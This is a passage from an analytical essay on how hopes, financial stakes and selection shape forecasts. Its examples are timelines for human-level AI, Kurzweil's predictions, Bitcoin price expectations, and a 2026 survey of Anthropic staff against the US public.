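More than a third of the 95 predictions placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala describe a cynical explanation in which forecasters have an incentive to report dates about twenty years away. Such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong before retirement.

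Taken literally, the explanation has the same problem as the Maes-Garreau law. A thirty-year-old who says "twenty years" will still be working when the date arrives, so young forecasters who wanted to be retired by then would have to choose more distant dates than older forecasters would. The correlation with age shows no sign of this. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a looser version, in which forecasters need only enough time for people to forget what they said. The coding may also have added to the cluster. For example, when Armstrong read "within fifty years" as a range, his midpoint rule turned it into a prediction of 25 years.

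The typical wait hardly changed over the decades. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the people who made them had expected about the same wait as everyone else. In AI Impacts' edited data, people writing before and after 2000 also expected similar waits. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. If forecasters had been measuring real progress towards AI, their expected waits should have shortened as it approached. A steady wait of about twenty years is more like a habit, although an honest person with no way to measure how far away AI was might have given the same answer in 1985 and 2005.

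### Who gives the early dates

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which would suggest that expertise was of no use. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Several people, including Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had made more than one prediction and so appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

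Armstrong then repeated the analysis, grouping people by what they actually did. The table combines his results with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Median date (since 2000) | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
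| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and futurists, the groups most likely to share transhumanist hopes, were therefore the most prone to predict AI in about twenty years. But the medians come from tiny samples of 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and six people in each of the remaining groups. The early date for futurists may also be partly circular. Grace suspected that the colleague who sorted the names was more likely to call people futurists if they sounded confident about futuristic technology.

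The eighteen-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is between their median predictions. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic people in each group were about five years apart, while the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart. The main difference is that few AGI researchers gave very distant dates. Selection would produce this pattern, but better information could too.

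All these people had also chosen to make their views public, and AI Impacts tried to measure how much that matters by comparing the public predictions with seven surveys of similar people. About half gave later dates, and the rest roughly agreed with the public predictions. The largest difference was 23 years and the next largest was 11, both from surveys that were not aimed at AGI researchers. AI Impacts estimates that publication bias makes the median public prediction too early by less than a decade.

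The effect seems small for AGI researchers. Their median date was 2033 in public statements, 2031 in one set of interviews, and 2040 in a survey at an AGI conference. The comparison is rough, partly because the interviews also counted among the public statements. Still, most of these researchers seem to have given early dates even when someone else raised the question, so a desire for publicity is unlikely to explain most of the eighteen-year gap.

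Some of the bias came from the people recording the predictions. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. The original database counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. In another case, someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never. The database recorded each "within seventy years" answer as a prediction of seventy years and ignored the other answers. AI Impacts corrected the errors of this kind that it found. It also removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which helped reduce the total from 95 predictions to 65. Under Armstrong's coding, these changes made little difference to the overall results. The median date stayed at 2030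 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil is the best-known transhumanist forecaster, and he has done more than most to make his forecasts checkable by attaching dates to them. He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini (2025) describe it in *Making AI Inevitable*, each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over and improves faster still, so overall progress remains exponential. Kurzweil extends this curve to predict a Singularity in the mid-2040s.

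This kind of reasoning can lead to a bold date even when the forecaster has no hope of being saved by what he predicts. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025. Adams was in his seventies and could not have expected to live that long.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described what the world would be like in 2009. He later graded his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), judging 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave him a success rate of 86%.

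Other people reached much lower figures. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, gave 30% of their ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side.

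Much of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried small devices in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as computers. He thought it was enough that a few companies and military units had displays that project images directly onto the eye. Someone who reads "computer" or "commonly" in the ordinary way will mark several of these predictions wrong.

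Whether a prediction counts as correct can also depend on when it is checked. In June 2009 nobody sold the translating telephone that Kurzweil had predicted, but by December several phones had popular translation apps. Kurzweil argued that he had made his predictions by decade, so one that came true a few years late was still "essentially correct".

The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions from the book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. One of Armstrong's volunteers mentioned a passage predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one right out of two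 even though the passage's only bold claim had failed. Some volunteers probably didn't know about the newest products, which may have lowered his score.

The programmer Dan Luu graded a different list of predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and gave Kurzweil 7%. That figure isn't directly comparable to Armstrong's 42%, but it can be better compared with the scores Luu gave other forecasters. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's record was ordinary for a famous futurist. Steve Yegge, a programmer who drew on his experience at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. Luu concluded that the accurate forecasters had deep knowledge of their subject, while the inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This partly supports the view that insiders have better information. However, Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory, and may have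 remembered them because they were right.

These percentages mean little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's review, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. Kurzweil took far bigger risks, and Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance. He judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Futurists may commonly grade themselves generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist accepted Kurzweil's score with a few quibbles and rated 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

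Many of Kurzweil's misses involve technologies that arrived late or have yet to arrive, but this does not prove that he expects things too soon. If someone predicts that a technology will exist by 2009 and it appears in 2004, the prediction is correct. In the 1980s, for example, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and it happened in 1997. Only late arrivals count as misses, so even an unbiased forecaster would seem to err on the early side. Kurzweil's number of misses is better evidence of bias, given how confident he was. He missed more when predicting further ahead, and volunteers who later graded his predictions for 2019 marked about half of them plainly false.

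### Adding a year of life every year

The deadline for Kurzweil's most personal forecast has also passed. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. He later explained that he meant remaining life expectancy. Someone with thirty years left would then still have at least thirty left a year later, and this could continue indefinitely.

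The forecast had not come true by 2011. Luu found that it had started from the wrong number. When Kurzweil wrote the essay, life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and by only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The worldwide figure was 0.3, mostly because poorer countries were catching up by preventing early deaths, which does little for a healthy American in his fifties. The rate of increase had been roughly steady since 1950 and was, if anything, slowing. In 2001 Kurzweil had expected to wait ten years, but by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was thirteen years away.

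Kurzweil's use of a generous round number here looks more like motivated forecasting than anything in the database of AI predictions. He usually plots a curve and extends it, but here that would have given a dull and unwelcome answer. However, Luu found similar rounding in Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power, where his own survival was less directly at stake, so he may have been protecting his theory of accelerating progress rather than his hope of a longer life. Because that hope rests on the theory, his forecasts alone don't show which he was protecting.

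### The 2029 date for human-level AI

Kurzweil's forecast for AI has been much more stable. He has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he treats this as the arrival of human-level AI. He was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029, so he fits the strong version of the Maes-Garreau law far better than most of the people in the database. The forecast was also early for its time. In AI Impacts' data, predictions made since 2000 had a median date of 2042 across all groups and 2051 among AI researchers outside AGI.

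In late 2026 Kurzweil's date no longer looks eccentric. FutureSearch tracked forecasters with good records and found that, between 2023 and 2025, most of them moved their AGI dates earlier. It defined AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Some leaders of AI companies now give dates close to Kurzweil's.

80,000 Hours thinks progress will probably be slower than those leaders expect, though perhaps by only a few years. A machine could also pass for a person in conversation well before it could do most intellectual work. Kurzweil's forecast looks likely to be right about the Turing test, but his date looks early, though still possible, for a machine that can do all intellectual work.

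Ray Kurzweil used the same theory to predict human-level AI by 2029 and rapidly rising life expectancy by 2011, and he badly wanted both. If the AI forecast comes true, it will be hard to explain his forecasts by his hopes alone. A critic who dismissed both in 2001 as the wishes of someone afraid to die would have been right about life expectancy but may prove wrong about AI.

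## Bitcoin holders and forecasts by people with money at stake

Bitcoin is a digital currency that began in 2009. It runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central bank. Bitcoin holders can gain just by persuading other people that the price will rise, because those people may then buy and push the price up. Kurzweil, by contrast, could not live longer by persuading people that life expectancy was about to rise sharply.

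Company shares can reward their owner through dividends even if nobody else sees their merits, but Bitcoin pays its holders nothing. *The Cryptocurrency Participation Puzzle* (Duchin, Solomon and colleagues) notes that the standard way to value an asset is to add up the payments it will make, which gives Bitcoin a price of zero. Anyone who values it above zero is relying on its usefulness for transactions or on what later buyers will pay.

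That usefulness depends on the price. *Equilibrium Bitcoin Pricing* (2020) points out that a bitcoin is far more useful for transactions when it is worth $15,000 than when it is worth $100. A forecast that Bitcoin will rise can therefore help cause the rise. If enough people believe the forecast and buy, the price goes up and each coin can carry larger payments, which gives people another reason to hold it. A forecast of a fall can help cause a fall in the same way.

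Holders therefore have a strong incentive to publish optimistic forecasts, and their correct forecasts are hard to interpret. The kidney association may attract donors by predicting a device by 2035, but the forecast will come true only if the device works. A holder who correctly predicts that Bitcoin will double may have understood something about it, or may just have been one of many people whose predictions helped raise the price.

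### What holders and non-holders expect

The best data on this come from *Do You Even Crypto, Bro?* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The researchers repeatedly surveyed a panel of about 80,000 US households that record their shopping for Nielsen, and got between 15,000 and 25,000 responses each time. In 2021, 2022 and 2025 they asked detailed questions about cryptocurrencies.

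| | Holders | Non-holders |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected return over the next year, 2021 | 22% | 7% |
| Average expected return over the next year, 2025 | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| Answered "don't know" about returns, 2021 | 54% | 87% |
| Gave crypto the highest risk rating, among those who rated it, 2021 | about 45% | about 63% |

The price of Bitcoin fell sharply in 2022, so both groups were too optimistic in 2021 and the holders were further off. The averages leave out everyone who answered "don't know", so the non-holders' average of 7% comes from only about one non-holder in eight.

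The survey was private, so respondents had nothing to gain by overstating their price forecasts. In 2021, only 4% of holders planned to sell, while 41% wanted to own more. Most holders therefore seem to have believed their forecasts, and an incentive to exaggerate explains little of this gap.

The gap is also unusual. In 2022, gold owners expected gold to return 9.9% over the next year, and non-owners expected 10.3%. Weber and colleagues found similar agreement about stocks and bonds, so owning an asset doesn't always seem to make people more optimistic about it.

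Cryptocurrency may be different because holding it can be part of a person's identity. Some holders said they wanted to support its development or be independent of banks, and libertarians were about seven percentage points more likely than Democrats to own some, after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics. But selection could also explain why holders expect higher returns. People buy cryptocurrency when they expect it to do well, and few buy it routinely, as they might buy stocks for a pension. Expected returns accounted for more of the variation in who owned cryptocurrency than all the personal characteristics in the survey combined.

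### Does belief lead to ownership, or ownership to belief?

In the spring of 2025, Weber and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether expectations affect buying. They randomly assigned respondents to a control group or to one of seven groups that each received a piece of information. They told one group that Bitcoin had returned 14.3% over the previous year, and showed another a chart of its price over the same period. Other groups learned about US stocks, the volatile shares of the retailer GameStop, or an inflation forecast.

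People who read the 14.3% figure raised their expected return on cryptocurrency by 3.2 percentage points relative to the control group. They also wanted to hold about two points more of their savings in it than the control group, which averaged 4.3%. About 11% of respondents had owned cryptocurrency before the experiment, and in later surveys those who had read the figure were 2.4 points more likely than the control group to own some. The chart raised expectations by only 1.2 points but had about the same effect on ownership.

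These results support the idea that belief leads to ownership. However, showing people a chart of US stock prices increased their later ownership of cryptocurrency by 2.3 percentage points without raising the returns they expected from it. This may be chance, since few people started or stopped owning cryptocurrency between surveys, or any chart of rising prices may encourage people to invest.

The experiment did not test whether owning bitcoin makes people more optimistic about it. A researcher could test this by giving bitcoins to randomly chosen people and comparing their forecasts with those of people who got nothing. Mayraz's experiment with Farmers and Bakers suggests that the recipients would become somewhat more optimistic. The survey cannot show how much of the holders' extra optimism came from owning bitcoin.

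People who had avoided cryptocurrency because they knew too little about it responded most strongly to the 14.3% figure, raising the share of savings they wanted to hold in it by nearly six percentage points. Those who considered it a bad investment raised theirs by less than one. The sceptics' smaller response could be motivated reasoning, but they may have already known more, in which case one year's return should not have changed their minds much.

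Most of the people who became more optimistic owned no cryptocurrency and so had no obvious reason to want it to rise. They seem to have assumed that an asset that had risen would keep rising. Weber and colleagues suggest that bubbles can form this way, when past gains attract buyers whose purchases produce further gains. A community can therefore become overoptimistic without any desirability bias, at least at first.

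### Late buyers in the 2017 boom

Bitcoin rose from about $2,000 to almost $20,000 between July and December 2017, then fell below $5,000 in 2018. In *Investors' Beliefs and Asset Prices*, Benetton and Compiani (2020) tried to measure how much optimistic newcomers had contributed to the rise. They used two consumer surveys and a trading platform's survey of investors' holdings and expectations. In the platform's survey, people who bought their first cryptocurrency late were substantially more optimistic than those who bought early.

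The researchers then modeled how much each investor would put into each currency, given the investor's beliefs and the currency's features. Price and demand affect each other, so they needed something that changed the price without changing what investors wanted. They used the cost of mining (the computing work that produces new coins), which depends on hardware prices and how hard each currency is to mine.

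With this model they estimated what Bitcoin would have cost in January 2018 under two conditions:

- **Less optimistic buyers.** They replaced everyone who first bought in 2018 with investors drawn at random from those who had bought earlier. The price fell by about $1,000, or 9%.
- **Fewer buyers.** They removed the 2018 buyers and replaced them with nobody. The price fell by about $3,500, or 30%.

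The newcomers' optimism therefore accounted for a little under a third of their effect on the price, and the increase in the number of buyers accounted for the rest. These figures depend on the model, since nobody can rerun the boom to check them. The newcomers' beliefs helped the price forecasts come true, but 9% is small next to a tenfold rise in six months, so those beliefs alone were far from enough to produce the boom.

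A later version of the study gave a different measure, with newer investors responsible for about 38% of the price rise in December 2017, according to *The Bitcoin Market Isn't Irrational*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The article also discloses that the researchers received money from a programme run by Ripple, a company that supports a rival currency. One of their results was that Ripple's currency would gain if investors worried more about Bitcoin's energy use. The funding gives readers a reason to check the assumptions behind that result, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

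The early buyers were not the most hopeful, which suggests that optimism didn't come mainly from years of attachment to Bitcoin. The late buyers had just watched the price soar, so they may have been extrapolating, like the people in the Cleveland experiment. Those who bought near the top also had losses to recover, which may have made them want a rise more than people who had bought at lower prices did. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

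### A price from scarcity

In 2019 a Dutch investment professional who writes as PlanB published a formula for the price of Bitcoin based on its stock-to-flow ratio. This ratio is the existing amount of a commodity divided by the amount produced in a year. In early 2020, according to City A.M.'s *S2F projections to send bitcoin to 6-digits?*, about 18.2 million coins existed and miners were producing 657,000 a year, so the ratio was nearly 28.

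Bitcoin's software cuts the production of new coins in half about every four years, an event called a halving. The halving of May 2020 raised the ratio of existing coins to yearly production to about 56, close to that of gold, and the halving of 2024 was due to raise it to about 120. PlanB's original article, which survives as Cryptowords' *Modeling Bitcoin’s Value with Scarcity*, hypothesized that scarcity, measured by this ratio, "directly drives value".

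PlanB revised the model in 2020 by fitting a line to six points: gold, silver and four stages in Bitcoin's history. Ainslie Bullion, a dealer in precious metals, gives the resulting formula:

*Market value in dollars = e^12.7598 × (stock-to-flow ratio)^4.1167*

A ratio of 56 gives a market value of $5.5 trillion, or $288,000 for each of 19 million coins. Because the exponent is large, doubling the ratio multiplies the value by about seventeen. At the ratio of 120 expected after the 2024 halving, the formula gives roughly $126 trillion, or more than $6 million a coin.

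The six points look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but such charts make large errors look small. The formula gives about $6.5 trillion for gold, whereas PlanB put gold's market value at $10.1 trillion.

The original model did well at first. International Business Times reported that the model predicted a Bitcoin price of $55,000 after the 2020 halving, and that PlanB had promised to abandon the analysis if the prediction failed. Bitcoin passed $63,000 in April 2021, although it soon dropped below $30,000. The revised model did much worse. The Daily Hodl (2020), a cryptocurrency news site, reported PlanB's forecast of $288,000 by the end of 2024. When Bitcoin passed $120,000 in 2025, it was still worth less than half that amount.

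The ratio is the model's only input, as Fidelity Digital Assets notes, so the formula gives the same price however many people want Bitcoin. The dates of future halvings are also public. If investors knew that a halving would multiply the price, they would buy beforehand, and the price would rise then rather than after the halving.

The ratio's close fit to past prices may also be a coincidence, because both rose over the same years. *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Shelton that tested this. The model explained returns in the data used to fit it, but it had "limited to no ability" to predict returns in later data. It no longer explained returns once Shelton allowed for the general effect of time. Shelton got positive returns by combining the ratio with several other signals, but that doesn't support the claim that scarcity alone sets the price.

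Baquero found no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably predicted the price one to six months ahead better than assuming it would stay the same. The holders who expected 22% in a year were therefore much more confident than any tested method could justify.

According to Baquero, PlanB still uses the model to forecast between $250,000 and $1 million for 2024 to 2028, in posts that sometimes get more than 500,000 views. He now says that it predicts averages over the period between halvings, and that it concerns Bitcoin's value, not its price. A market price below the forecast can then be taken as evidence that Bitcoin is cheap, and no price could show that the model is wrong.

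Some of PlanB's critics also want Bitcoin to succeed. In *Stock-to-Flow Reality*, the pseudonymous supporter Croesus objects that PlanB drew a single line instead of giving a range of prices, and raised the targets twice while followers treated them as promises. A range would have been more honest about the uncertainty, though probably less popular. PlanB may sincerely believe the revised claims, so the episode doesn't show whether the model lasted because of a desire for Bitcoin to succeed or because of the rewards of a large audience.

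### Prices and adoption

Supporters of Bitcoin also predict that people will use it and other blockchain systems widely. A high price doesn't prove this, because a few people can bid up an asset they rarely use. In surveys by Weber and colleagues, the share of US households that owned cryptocurrency rose from less than 2% in 2018 to about 12% by mid-2023, even though Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply in 2022. Ownership was again about 12% in 2025, when the price reached a record. Most owners said they held it as an investment, and far fewer mentioned using it for transactions.

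In March 2015, for its report *Deep Shift*, the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when 21 technological milestones would occur, and received 816 responses. 57.9% of respondents expected a tenth of world GDP to be stored on blockchains by 2025, while 20.4% said this would never happen.

The report also gives an average date of 2027. The median must have been 2025 or earlier, and the average is later because a minority of very late answers raised it. The average would have been even later if the Forum had included people who answered "never".

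The forecast was far too high. At $120,000 each, 19 million bitcoins are worth about $2.3 trillion, or roughly 3% of the $80 trillion that the World Economic Forum used for world GDP in 2015, and a smaller share of the larger 2025 economy. For the total on blockchains to reach a tenth of even the 2015 figure, everything else on them would have had to be worth more than twice as much as Bitcoin, which has long been the largest part of the market.

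This calculation may even make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The Forum's report divided the market value of all bitcoins by annual GDP, so a rise in the price would count as progress even if nobody used Bitcoin for anything new. The Nation's *WEF 2026 flags crypto turning point as global finance shifts* (January 2026) reported that the Forum still saw digital assets at a turning point, with blockchains only now moving beyond experimental uses.

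The executives' mistake can be explained without a financial stake in Bitcoin. They were more doubtful about blockchains than about almost anything else in the survey. Only the prediction that an AI machine would sit on a company's board by 2025 got less support. 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of the cars on US roads by that year, 82% expected an implantable phone, and 76% expected a transplant of a 3D-printed liver. None of these happened. The respondents worked in technology and were too optimistic about most of the technologies, which could reflect desirability bias, selection or ignorance of how slowly cars and hospitals change.

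### Scoring direction and date separately

Holders have a good reply to all this. Croesus notes that Bitcoin cost about $4,000 when PlanB's model appeared in 2019. Someone who trusted the model and bought then had made about thirty times their money by 2025, even though PlanB's later forecast of $288,000 failed. Sceptics who used the standard valuation method and concluded that Bitcoin was worth nothing missed the gain. Duchin and colleagues argue that there are good reasons not to invest heavily in cryptocurrency, but that holding none is much harder to justify.

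The reply is strong enough that a fair assessment should score the direction of a forecast separately from its size and date.

| Forecast | Direction | Size and date |
|---|---|---|
| PlanB, 2019: $55,000 after the 2020 halving | Right | Reached within a year, then lost |
| PlanB, 2020: $288,000 by the end of 2024 | Right | Less than half of it even in 2025 |
| Holders, 2021: up 22% in a year | Wrong | Wrong |
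| Non-holders, 2021: up 7% in a year | Wrong | Wrong, but closer |
| Technology executives, 2015: a tenth of world GDP on blockchains by 2025 | Right | Far too high |

The direction score needs a deadline too, because a forecast that Bitcoin's price will eventually rise can never be proved wrong. A correct forecast of direction is also weaker evidence of insight for Bitcoin than for an artificial kidney, because believers helped raise Bitcoin's price by buying it.

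Using Bitcoin as the example also makes believers look like better forecasters than they are. One website listed more than 2,300 cryptocurrencies by January 2020, up from seven in April 2013. People who were equally confident about currencies that failed are less likely to bring up their record.

A large profit doesn't show that the buyer's forecast was right. Suppose someone in 2012 gave Bitcoin a 5% chance of rising a hundredfold and a 95% chance of becoming worthless. A small investment would have been a good bet, with an average return of five times the stake, even though the buyer thought they would probably lose the money. If the price rose a hundredfold, this buyer would make as much as someone who invested the same amount and had been certain of the rise. The gains support the view that Bitcoin had a real chance of success, but they don't show that the people who called success certain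 were right.

Those gains also came with great risk. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class*, find that cryptocurrency prices make frequent, large jumps, and that cryptocurrencies have so far performed about as well as traditional investments after adjusting for risk. Someone who bought near the peak in December 2017 and needed the money a year later lost about three quarters of it. That buyer had to be right about when the price would rise, while someone who bought in 2019 and could wait six years only had to be right that it would rise.

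## AI company staff and leaders

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so, like Bitcoin holders, they gain when other people become more hopeful about the technology. But they also build the technology they forecast, and they can use new models before the public does. If they expect faster progress than everyone else, the reason could be the shares, what they have seen at work, or the beliefs that made them apply for the job.

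The largest comparison of AI company staff with the public is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions.

### The surveys of August 2026

In one set of questions, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents did not have to guess whether anyone would use AI for them. Junghwan Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, gives many details of the method. All the staff answered questions about 2030, while half of the public answered questions about 2030 and half about 2027.

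| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of one's current work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of one's own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

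Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model and calculated the growth those answers implied. Nobody in either group forecast growth directly. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years, but the staff never said they expected that.

The two samples differ in ways that could affect the comparison. The public sample came from a volunteer online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting these respondents as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

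About a quarter of employees answered, judging by the end-of-September headcount in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to reply. But 91% of those who replied expected a Nobel-level discovery, so for the whole staff to be no more hopeful than the public, no more than about 22% of the rest could have expected one. Colleagues are unlikely to differ that much.

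### What the staff had experienced

Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities, not in their theories of the labour market.

The survey supports the first part of this conclusion much better than the second. It shows that the disagreement starts with how much AI will be able to do, but not where those expectations came from. An employee who believed, because she owned shares, that AI would take over most of her work would predict unemployment by the same reasoning as a colleague who believed it after watching AI take over the work.

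The staff had unusual experiences. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that non-technical employees went from using AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 to 90 times a month the following May. Zhou also reports that agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents were active for a little over one hour per employee hour.

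The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. This doesn't fit well with the explanation from experience, since daily contact with the newest models should have made the most difference there. Sacher and colleagues could reply that the staff had learned how fast AI was changing. Someone who has seen their job transformed twice in a year will probably expect the trend to continue, while someone who tried a chatbot once last month hasn't seen a trend. The groups also disagreed about how much time AI saves now. But many of the staff write software, which AI does particularly well, and saving more time on current tasks doesn't necessarily mean that AI will progress faster.

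Anthropic also surveyed Claude users outside the company, as described in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The typical user said AI could already handle a far larger share of their work than the 28% that American workers expected by 2030. Few of these users can have held Anthropic shares, which suggests that people can give high estimates without a financial stake. But these users had chosen to use Claude, and people who find AI unhelpful presumably stop using it.

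The users' expectations about the pace of progress were also "strikingly consistent" across professions, places and levels of experience. If contact with capable AI made people expect rapid progress, one might expect programmers to predict faster progress than other users, because their work has changed most.

### Shares, culture and recruitment

Staff have a large financial stake. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts wages at more than $100,000 per person per month. Pay also includes equity, and according to Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company will match employees' donations of up to a quarter of their equity grant. Even employees who plan to donate their shares have a reason to want them to be valuable.

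Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, ten days after publishing the survey. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November and later fell towards $1 trillion. Investors would value the company this highly only if they expected AI to become far more useful. The company therefore had a reason to publish results showing that the people closest to the technology expected so much from it, although a forecast of higher unemployment is an unusual thing to publicise. The timing doesn't show that employees exaggerated in August.

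We also don't know which answer the staff would have liked to be true. According to Nolan, the company was founded by people who thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. In the prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee could want the shares to rise and still hope that AI improves slowly. The question about their own jobs also evokes both hope and dread, since few people simply look forward to a machine doing 80% of their work. Desirability bias may therefore push employees' forecasts in different directions, and we can't work out the net effect from their shares alone.

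The direction of selection is clearer, because someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away has little reason to join a company founded to make it safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was working on the prospect of "AI soon" well before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, on a team that investigated a set of hypotheses beginning with that one (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He is only one person, though, and many of the thousands of others Anthropic has since hired may have joined for the pay or the engineering.

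People leave AI companies for different reasons than in the imagined kidney association, where members left when they decided the device was far off. Jacob Coxon, the best-known person to leave Anthropic recently, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company was developing advanced AI recklessly. Nolan reports that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If others leave for the same reason, the companies might lose some of the people who expect advanced AI soonest.

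Anthropic's rapid hiring would make some of these explanations fairly easy to separate. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The company could ask new recruits for forecasts on their first day, as in the timing test suggested for the kidney association. If 91% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery, working there could not have caused the expectation. A comparison of employees with large and small shareholdings would be harder to interpret, because early employees have both more valuable shares and more experience.

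In a 2024 survey, even specialists' trust in AI companies varied with where they worked. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* covers 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the experts in business were not just more trusting in general. They may have come to trust companies by working in one, or they may have taken the job because they already trusted them. Pew did not ask either group when AGI would arrive.

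### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The staff were asked about 2030, but much of the evidence on their boldest answer came within three months. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) for treating famous problems as a benchmark, but accepted that AI could now solve major ones.

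On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described one of the 6 October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a statement about prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

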